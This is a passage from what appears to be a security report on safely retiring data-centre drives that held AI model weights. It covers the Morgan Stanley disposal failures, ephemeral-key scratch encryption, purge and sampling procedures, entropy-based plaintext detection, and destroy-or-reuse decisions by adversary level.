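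The mover handled about 4,900 devices, including some 1,000 hard drives from 53 storage arrays. The buyer issued certificates stating only that it had taken possession of the devices. The mover forwarded these certificates to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and nobody there read them. In October 2017, a consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the drives at an online auction and could read the firm's data. Morgan Stanley obtained 14 more drives from another buyer in 2021, and 13 of them together contained at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives are still missing.

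These arrays split data across their drives, as the 1,000-drive pool does. Reading the data required most of an array's drives, assembled in the right order. Morgan Stanley's policy therefore advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. But the mover took away whole shelves with the drives still in them, and the next firm sold shelves that still held their drives. Because a shelf is easiest to remove with its drives in place, an AI developer that relies on spreading shards across many drives could lose that protection in the same way.

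Morgan Stanley's branch offices provide the closest parallel to a model cache. Each had a device that stored fragments of recently used documents, so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data centre every time. The devices could encrypt their contents, but Morgan Stanley didn't switch this on until 2018. Because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, the devices then encrypted only newly written data, so older data stayed in plaintext unless it was overwritten.

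Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these devices in 2019. In February 2020 it realised that four were missing and discovered the encryption flaw. A wider inventory in 2021 found that 38 more had disappeared, including some retired earlier. All 42 may have contained unencrypted customer data. S&P Global cites a report, based on court papers, that the company later recovered servers that went missing after a 2019 transfer to an outside vendor. The SEC's order doesn't mention this recovery, and it's unclear whether the two accounts are about the same devices.

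The OCC, which regulates US national banks, imposed a $60 million penalty in its *Consent Order* (2020). It found, among other things, that the banks had failed to keep an appropriate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied either regulator's findings.

Recording a device as "supports encryption", or even "encryption enabled", doesn't establish that a drive only ever received ciphertext. Either entry would have been accurate for those branch devices from 2018 onwards.

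Readable data on second-hand drives is common. In 2019, Blancco and the data recovery company Ontrack published a test of 159 used drives they had bought on eBay in the US, the UK, Germany and Finland. They found sensitive data on 42% of the drives and personal information on 15%, although the sellers had said the drives were clean. Blancco sells erasure software, and eBay purchases are a poor sample of drives leaving a professional data centre, so the percentages don't predict how many of a developer's retired drives would still hold readable data. The results do suggest that a seller's assurance is weak evidence that a drive has been erased.

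### Keeping plaintext off the drives

The strongest remedy is to give hosts no writable local drive. A host can boot over the network and run from memory, keep its checkpoints on a RAM disk, and send only ciphertext to the pool. Serving hosts can read weights from storage straight into memory. Google Cloud's *Storage best practices for AI/ML workloads on TPU VMs* recommends a tool that does this, Run:ai Model Streamer, for downloading models. A host with a 400 Gbit/s network card could in theory load the example model's 2 TB in 40 seconds, if the storage system could send it that fast.

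Removing the drives from a host doesn't protect the network storage it writes to. The host can still send a crash dump to a shared server or save a converted model to a network directory in plaintext. It also can't move its optimizer state to a local drive, so some jobs will need more GPUs or more memory.

Hosts that do need local space can encrypt it with a key that exists only until the next restart. On Linux, the procedure looks like this:

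1. When the host starts, it generates a random key and keeps it only in memory.
2. It opens the scratch drive as an encrypted volume under that key and creates an empty file system on it.
3. It points the tools there. `HF_HOME`, DeepSpeed's offload directory, temporary files and crash dumps all need to be on the encrypted volume, and swap needs the same kind of encryption.
4. When the host restarts or loses power, the key disappears, and the next start begins again with a new key.

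Nobody has to back up this key, because scratch data is replaceable. Once the host shuts down, the key no longer exists, provided nothing copied it out of memory. This method works even if the drive has failed. Releasing the drive then counts as a cryptographic erase if NIST's other conditions hold. Using a single AES-XTS key for a 3.84 TB volume would exceed the recommended limit on data per key, but not the mandatory limit.

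The procedure protects only what the tools write to that volume. A program that ignores the setting may write to the system drive, and a full memory dump may save the scratch key along with the weights. Hibernation has to be off for the same reason. The host must download its models again after each restart, which gives engineers a reason to put the cache on an ordinary partition.

Encrypting the whole drive, underneath the application's own encryption, protects files written to the wrong directory. It is a weaker remedy because somebody has to store the key for as long as the drive is in service and then destroy it. For drives that may fail, a separate key for each drive, held by the server, is safer than relying on self-encrypting drives. A server's boot partition often stays unencrypted, so crash dumps and temporary files shouldn't go there. Neither whole-drive encryption nor encrypted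 scratch space protects plaintext that was already on the drive.

Inventories and searches are the weakest remedy, because they only find plaintext that has already reached a drive. The organisation can require teams to register every copy of the weights, with its format and the machine that holds it, and then search its machines for unregistered copies. Some are easy to find because Hugging Face's library starts the names of its cached model folders with `models--`. It also derives the names of the files in `blobs` from their contents, so a search can identify an exact copy of a known model without opening it. Searches for very large files and for tensor names in readable headers will find others.

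A search for exact copies will miss converted or quantised copies because their contents are different. A search of the file system will also miss deleted files, stale flash pages, and machines that were switched off at the time. If the search finds plaintext weights, the organisation should record the drive's serial number and purge or destroy the drive before it leaves the facility. A drive may still hold plaintext even if the search finds nothing, so testing the drive itself after removal is also useful.

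## Checking a batch of drives and deciding where each goes

A batch of retired drives usually mixes working and failed drives from different machines. The organisation has to judge each drive by its own history, since one plaintext cache can hold a complete model. It also has to judge the batch as a whole, because a hundred drives from the 1,000-drive pool together hold a tenth of every checkpoint stored there, and selling them all to one reseller gives that reseller the full tenth.

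### The release procedure

Sampling has to come before purging, because a purge destroys the evidence that a drive ever held plaintext.

1. A technician scans the serial number on the label, compares it with the number the drive reports electronically, and looks up every machine and pool the drive has served in. Most drives also count their powered-on hours. If a drive reports 20,000 hours and the records cover 12,000, nobody knows what it stored for the other 8,000.
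2. A reviewer confirms that encryption was running before the first sensitive data reached the drive, or that someone purged the drive in between. A setting is weak evidence, since Morgan Stanley's branch devices had encryption switched on and still held plaintext.
3. The reviewer lists every key that covers the drive's contents and notes whether each is in use, only in backup or destroyed. The most exposed key determines the status of the whole drive.
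4. If the drive still works, a test station reads random samples and looks for plaintext. If it finds any, the reviewer also holds back every drive with a similar history, because the same fault probably affected them.
5. If the drive can carry out a purge command, the technician runs one, even if the encryption records are perfect.
6. The technician records the results, and somebody who did none of the earlier steps approves the drive's destination.

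Besides cryptographic erase, SNIA describes two kinds of built-in purge command. The built-in overwrite reaches areas that ordinary host writes would miss, and most hard disks support it even if they can't do a cryptographic erase. Block erase clears the flash blocks of a solid-state drive. Overwriting a 30 TB hard disk at 250 MB/s takes about 33 hours, but each drive does the work itself, so a whole shelf can run at once.

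Purging a working drive therefore takes little effort, and it removes plaintext that nobody knew about. It also protects the data if someone later finds a flaw in the application's encryption.

In the draft NIST guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish two checks after a purge. Verification confirms that the command finished without errors. Validation is the decision on whether the data can no longer be recovered. A drive can fail validation even if the command succeeded, for example because part of the drive had stopped responding. They consider elaborate sampling unnecessary unless the organisation requires it, and BitRaser reports the same about the final edition.

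A much smaller check can catch a drive that reports success without doing anything. The test station keeps hashes of a few hundred blocks that it read in step 4, then reads the same addresses after the purge. If blocks that contained data still have the same hashes, the purge failed.

The certificate proposed in the draft includes the drive's make, model, serial number and source, the sanitization method and technique, the tool and its version, the method of verification, the destination if known, and the people responsible. If the organisation is relying on a drive's encryption to protect the data after it leaves, it should add the date encryption began, the identifiers and states of the keys, and the sampling results.

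Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if tracking breaks down before drives reach the sanitization stage, certificates show only that particular drives were sanitized. The organisation should therefore also reconcile its totals to confirm that every drive it ever bought is in service, in the cage or covered by a certificate.

### What an entropy test can detect

The simplest test for plaintext measures how evenly a sample uses the 256 possible byte values. If *p(x)* is the fraction of bytes in the sample with the value *x*, the entropy in bits per byte is

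H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Ciphertext uses all 256 byte values about equally, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. A 4 KiB sample scores about 7.95 because 4,096 random bytes are not spread perfectly evenly. Scores vary so little between samples that a threshold of 7.9 would almost never flag ciphertext by mistake.

Ordinary 16-bit weights score much lower. Each number in the common BF16 format has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (its rough size) and 7 for its mantissa (its exact value within that range). Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured how much information these bits carry in several language models. The signs and mantissas were close to random, but the 8-bit exponents carried only about 2.6 bits of information, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred.

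These add up to 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits of information in every 16. Zhang and colleagues used this redundancy to compress models without changing any weights. Their format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, and uses about 11 bits per weight. It reduced Llama 3.1 405B from 812 to 551 GB.

In each pair of bytes, nearly all of the predictability is in the byte that contains the sign and most of the exponent. If the weights follow a normal distribution, counting the byte values in a sample gives an entropy of a little over 6 bits per byte, well below the threshold. The 32-bit numbers in a checkpoint are harder to detect because they have the same predictable exponent but a longer mantissa. Their entropy is about 7.3 bits per byte, which is still low enough to detect.

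| Content of the sample | Approximate score | Result with a threshold of 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 7.95 | Passes |
| 16-bit weights | A little over 6 | Caught |
| 32-bit weights | 7.3 | Caught |
| Weights in DFloat11 or a similar compressed format | Close to 7.95 | Passes, although it is plaintext |
| 4-bit weights | Depends on the format, and can be close to 7.95 | May pass, although it is plaintext |
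| Unused space filled with zeros | 0 | Flagged, but harmless |

A high score therefore doesn't prove that a sample is encrypted. DFloat11 removes the pattern the test detects. Some 4-bit formats choose their 16 levels so that each represents about the same number of weights, which also makes the bytes look random. This is a serious weakness in the test, because a 4-bit copy is the smallest useful copy of the model.

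Researchers have tried to distinguish compressed data from ciphertext by other means. In *EnCoD*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to do this for fragments as small as 512 bytes. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) reports 86% accuracy at that size, and up to 100% on 8 KB fragments of familiar formats such as PDF and JPEG. Its categories are archives, documents, images, audio and video, so the results don't show how well the classifier would recognise quantised weights. Even 86% is too low for checking drives, because a classifier that mislabelled 14% of ciphertext samples would raise about 360 false alarms in 2,570 reads of a clean drive.

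Checking authentication tags is more reliable than the entropy test. If a stored chunk has a valid AES-GCM tag under the key for its shard, the chunk is ciphertext that the organisation's own software produced. The storage pool can run this check while the drive is still in service, so the test station never needs the keys. The check can't identify old ciphertext whose key no longer exists, so the entropy test is still useful for the rest of the drive. The station can also search its samples for the tensor names and file headers of known model formats.

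### How many random reads are enough

Reading all of a 30 TB hard disk takes about 33 hours, so it is tempting to read only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the drive contains plaintext, and each read is independent and equally likely to land anywhere on the drive, the chance that *n* reads all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

To find the plaintext with 95% probability, this has to be at most 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

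For 35 GB on a 30 TB drive, *f* is about 0.00117 and *n* is about 2,570. The table's figures apply if the hard disk can make 80 random reads per second and the test detects any plaintext it reads.

| Plaintext on a 30 TB drive | Random reads for a 95% chance of finding it | Time on a hard disk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the example model in 16 bits | 44 | Under 1 second |
| 35 GB, a model with 17.5 billion parameters in 16 bits | About 2,570 | 32 seconds |
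| 14 GB, one checkpoint shard | About 6,420 | 80 seconds |
| 1 GB | About 90,000 | 19 minutes |

Sampling is quick enough that an organisation may as well take 90,000 reads from every working drive. It can still miss small items such as a plaintext data key, which is only 32 bytes. Even an entropy check of the whole drive wouldn't reveal the key, because the key is itself random.

The choice of addresses matters much more than the size of each read, because reading only the first few gigabytes of a drive reveals nothing about the rest. If the test detects only half of the plaintext it reads, because the other half is compressed, the station needs about twice as many reads. No number of reads can reach a solid-state drive's spare flash or the failing blocks that the drive has taken out of use.

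The chance that a drive is free of plaintext after a clean result also depends on how likely plaintext was before the test, so a clean result doesn't mean that the chance is 95%. Suppose that in a well-run pool one drive in 100 contains 35 GB of plaintext. After 2,570 clean reads, the chance that a particular drive contains that much falls to about 1 in 2,000. If half the drives in a group contain that much plaintext, the chance after the same result is still about 1 in 21. Sampling can therefore only supplement good records.

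Sampling works better on faults that affect a whole batch. If a wrong setting put 35 GB of plaintext on each of 20 drives, 130 reads from each drive would have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If only one drive held 35 GB of plaintext, 130 reads from that drive would have a 14% chance of finding it.

### Five drives

The organisation can purge and sell a working drive from the encrypted checkpoint store if the records and samples both indicate that it has held only ciphertext. A buyer would have to defeat both the purge and the encryption to read the data. If the purge reports an error, the organisation should treat the drive as failed.

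The technician can neither sample nor purge a failed drive from the same store, so the decision depends on the records and the keys. A drive that no longer responds to a server may still be readable after a laboratory replaces its electronics. If the drive had its own outer encryption key from first use, and the organisation has destroyed every copy of that key, the drive can go back to the manufacturer. If the only keys are data keys still in use, the drive should stay in the cage until the next round of re-encryption. If the warranty would expire first, the organisation should usually give up the claim, which costs it the price of one drive.

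**A local scratch drive** may have held a complete model in a download cache, along with crash dumps and optimizer state. The organisation should assume that it held them in plaintext unless the host encrypted the whole drive from first use with a key that disappeared at shutdown. Without that protection, a working scratch drive should get a block erase or a built-in overwrite and then stay in the facility. The purge may well work, but it depends entirely on the manufacturer's software, and an error could expose all of the weights. A failed scratch drive that held plaintext should be destroyed on site.

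**A server's boot drive** should normally be destroyed too, even if it works. Part of it often stays unencrypted, and it may contain logs, access tokens, data keys or keys sealed to the server. Anyone who recovers those secrets can use them to decrypt other drives that left years earlier. Boot drives are also usually small, so they have little resale value. Blancco recommends a rule from the IEEE 2883.1-2025 guide to choosing sanitization methods, which is to sanitize a drive to the standard that its most sensitive data requires.

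The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC System Life Cycle Disposal Phase* requires staff to assume that a drive of unknown status has not been sanitized. For an AI developer, this means assuming that the drive contains plaintext weights, so destroying the application's keys isn't enough. The organisation can purge a working drive and keep it for internal use, but should destroy a failed one. A self-encrypting drive has encrypted its contents since it was made, so its own cryptographic erase may work whatever its history, but a second purge method protects against a faulty implementation.

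### How the adversary and the age of the weights change the answer

These decisions suit a valuable model and a capable adversary. The table shows how they vary across RAND's security levels. It assumes that each drive passes the checks that apply to it, and that the scratch drive had no encryption of its own.

| Drive | Level 2: opportunistic professionals | Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Levels 4 and 5: leading states |
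|---|---|---|---|
| Working, from the encrypted store | Purge and sell | Purge and sell | Purge, and sell only once the keys are destroyed |
| Failed, from the encrypted store | Return it if the organisation accepts the risk of a key still in use | Return it once the keys are destroyed | Destroy it, unless it had its own key from first use and that key is gone |
| Scratch drive | Purge and sell | Purge and reuse inside | Destroy |
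| Boot drive | Purge and reuse inside | Destroy | Destroy |
| Unknown history, working | Purge and reuse inside | Purge and reuse inside | Destroy |

The organisation should choose the column according to the model, not the buyer. A foreign government is interested in a frontier model even if the drive's first buyer is a local school, but probably not in a small model for sorting support tickets, even if that drive ends up abroad. Thiergart and colleagues define the strongest adversary as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If a used drive cost $200, that adversary could buy 6,000 of them for about a thousandth of its budget.

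Some drives become safe to release over time without further work. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights next year, it can keep the drives until then, when the weights will no longer need protection. The drives may still contain unpublished checkpoints, training data or credentials, which the reviewer has to consider separately. If a model's value is purely commercial and will last about two years, the developer may accept releasing a drive whose key will remain in use for that long. If the model could help somebody build a weapon, the developer should destroy either the keys or the drive.

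Drives waiting to leave need little space. In a fleet of 10,000, the 420 drives that fail in three years take up about 0.16 cubic metres, which fits in a cabinet. The main drawbacks of waiting are missed warranty deadlines and the need to guard the cabinet.

### What cloud providers and AI developers do

Google encrypts customer data at rest, but for years it did not consider encryption enough to release a drive. Google Cloud said it tracked its storage media and completely overwrote each drive before releasing it. If overwriting was impossible or ineffective, Google destroyed the drive.

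Google changed this policy in November 2025. According to Note's *The future of media sanitization at Google*, which summarizes the company's announcement, Google considered overwriting whole drives unsustainable with modern storage and moved to cryptographic erase. The new method uses several layers of encryption and independent verification, and reduces the number of drives Google has to destroy. Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* also reports the change, and says Google now relies entirely on cryptographic erase.

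This is the strongest precedent for releasing encrypted drives, but it relies on destroying keys. Google can't destroy its shared wrapping keys whenever one drive retires, so it presumably destroys the drive's own key and keeps the other layers as a fallback. An AI developer would take a greater risk by returning a failed drive while the drive's only keys are still in use.

The evidence on Microsoft and AWS is weaker. TechTarget's *How Azure AWS Google handle data destruction in the cloud* reported that large providers track every hard disk by serial number and shred or similarly destroy it at the end of its life. The article is older, and Google's change shows how quickly such descriptions can go out of date. A developer that stores weights with Microsoft or AWS should ask what the provider does now, especially with failed drives.

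Some organisations have combined encryption with destruction. In *Magnetic media destruction question*, a mailing-list discussion, one contributor recalled a data centre that encrypted probably all its data before writing it to disk, but still destroyed every disk before it left. The policy makes sense for an operator that doesn't want to rely on its own key management for years.

AI developers' public proposals are also cautious. OpenAI's 2024 proposal would keep even encrypted drives in the building, though OpenAI's actual practice may differ. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted physical media for large transfers between the isolated networks that hold weights. This lets an encrypted drive leave a building, but only under guard and on its way to another secure facility. The draft's ten families of security controls, chosen because they take years to prepare,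 don't include media protection.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. It found that common security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoint systems, and that frontier developers must either treat their facilities as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. A developer therefore can't justify releasing a drive just by citing normal industry practice.

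### Destroying drives or reusing them

The case for destroying a drive anyway is that nobody has to trust a key service, a drive manufacturer or a set of old records. Chandramouli and colleagues call destruction the most certain method, though they add that it is expensive and creates waste. It also costs little compared with a frontier model. Suppose a developer could sell 6,000 working drives over three years for $200 each, and that a theft of its weights would cost it $1 billion. The sales would bring in $1.2 million, which would justify an added risk of theft of at most

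1.2 million / 1 billion = 0.12%

That margin is too small for a drive that depends on a key staying secret. If the key has a 5% chance of leaking within five years, as in the earlier illustration, selling the drives would pay only if the chance that a thief with the key also had the right drives was below about 2.5%. Destroying the keys and purging the drives lowers the risk, because both protections would then have to fail. These prices are examples, and a developer can substitute its own.

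Advocates of reuse reply that destruction is less reliable than it looks. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, argues that destruction alone isn't secure, and that encryption and built-in sanitization commands can make recovery infeasible. It also notes that most defective drives end up in a shredder. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising storage media for anything but the least sensitive data, because even small pieces can now hold a lot of data. BitRaser reports that this advice is also in the final edition.

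If a 30 TB solid-state drive spreads every file across 32 flash packages, each package holds nearly 1 TB, including about 3% of every large file. A shredder that cuts the drive into 2 cm pieces could leave some packages whole, so a drive that contains plaintext weights needs a more thorough method, such as melting or incineration. Intact packages are much less of a concern if the drive has held only ciphertext, because they reveal nothing without the key. Encryption is therefore worthwhile even for an organisation that destroys every drive, particularly if a contractor does the shredding.

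The case for reuse is strongest for working drives. The Circular Drive Initiative found that most of the decommissioned drives it counted were fit for further use, and Chandramouli and colleagues report that many organisations are becoming less willing to destroy drives. A developer can get much of the benefit of reuse without selling its drives, by purging the working ones and moving them to less sensitive systems in the same facility. It has to keep a record of each drive's earlier use, because a drive that once held model weights may otherwise be mistaken for an ordinary office drive when it is retired again.
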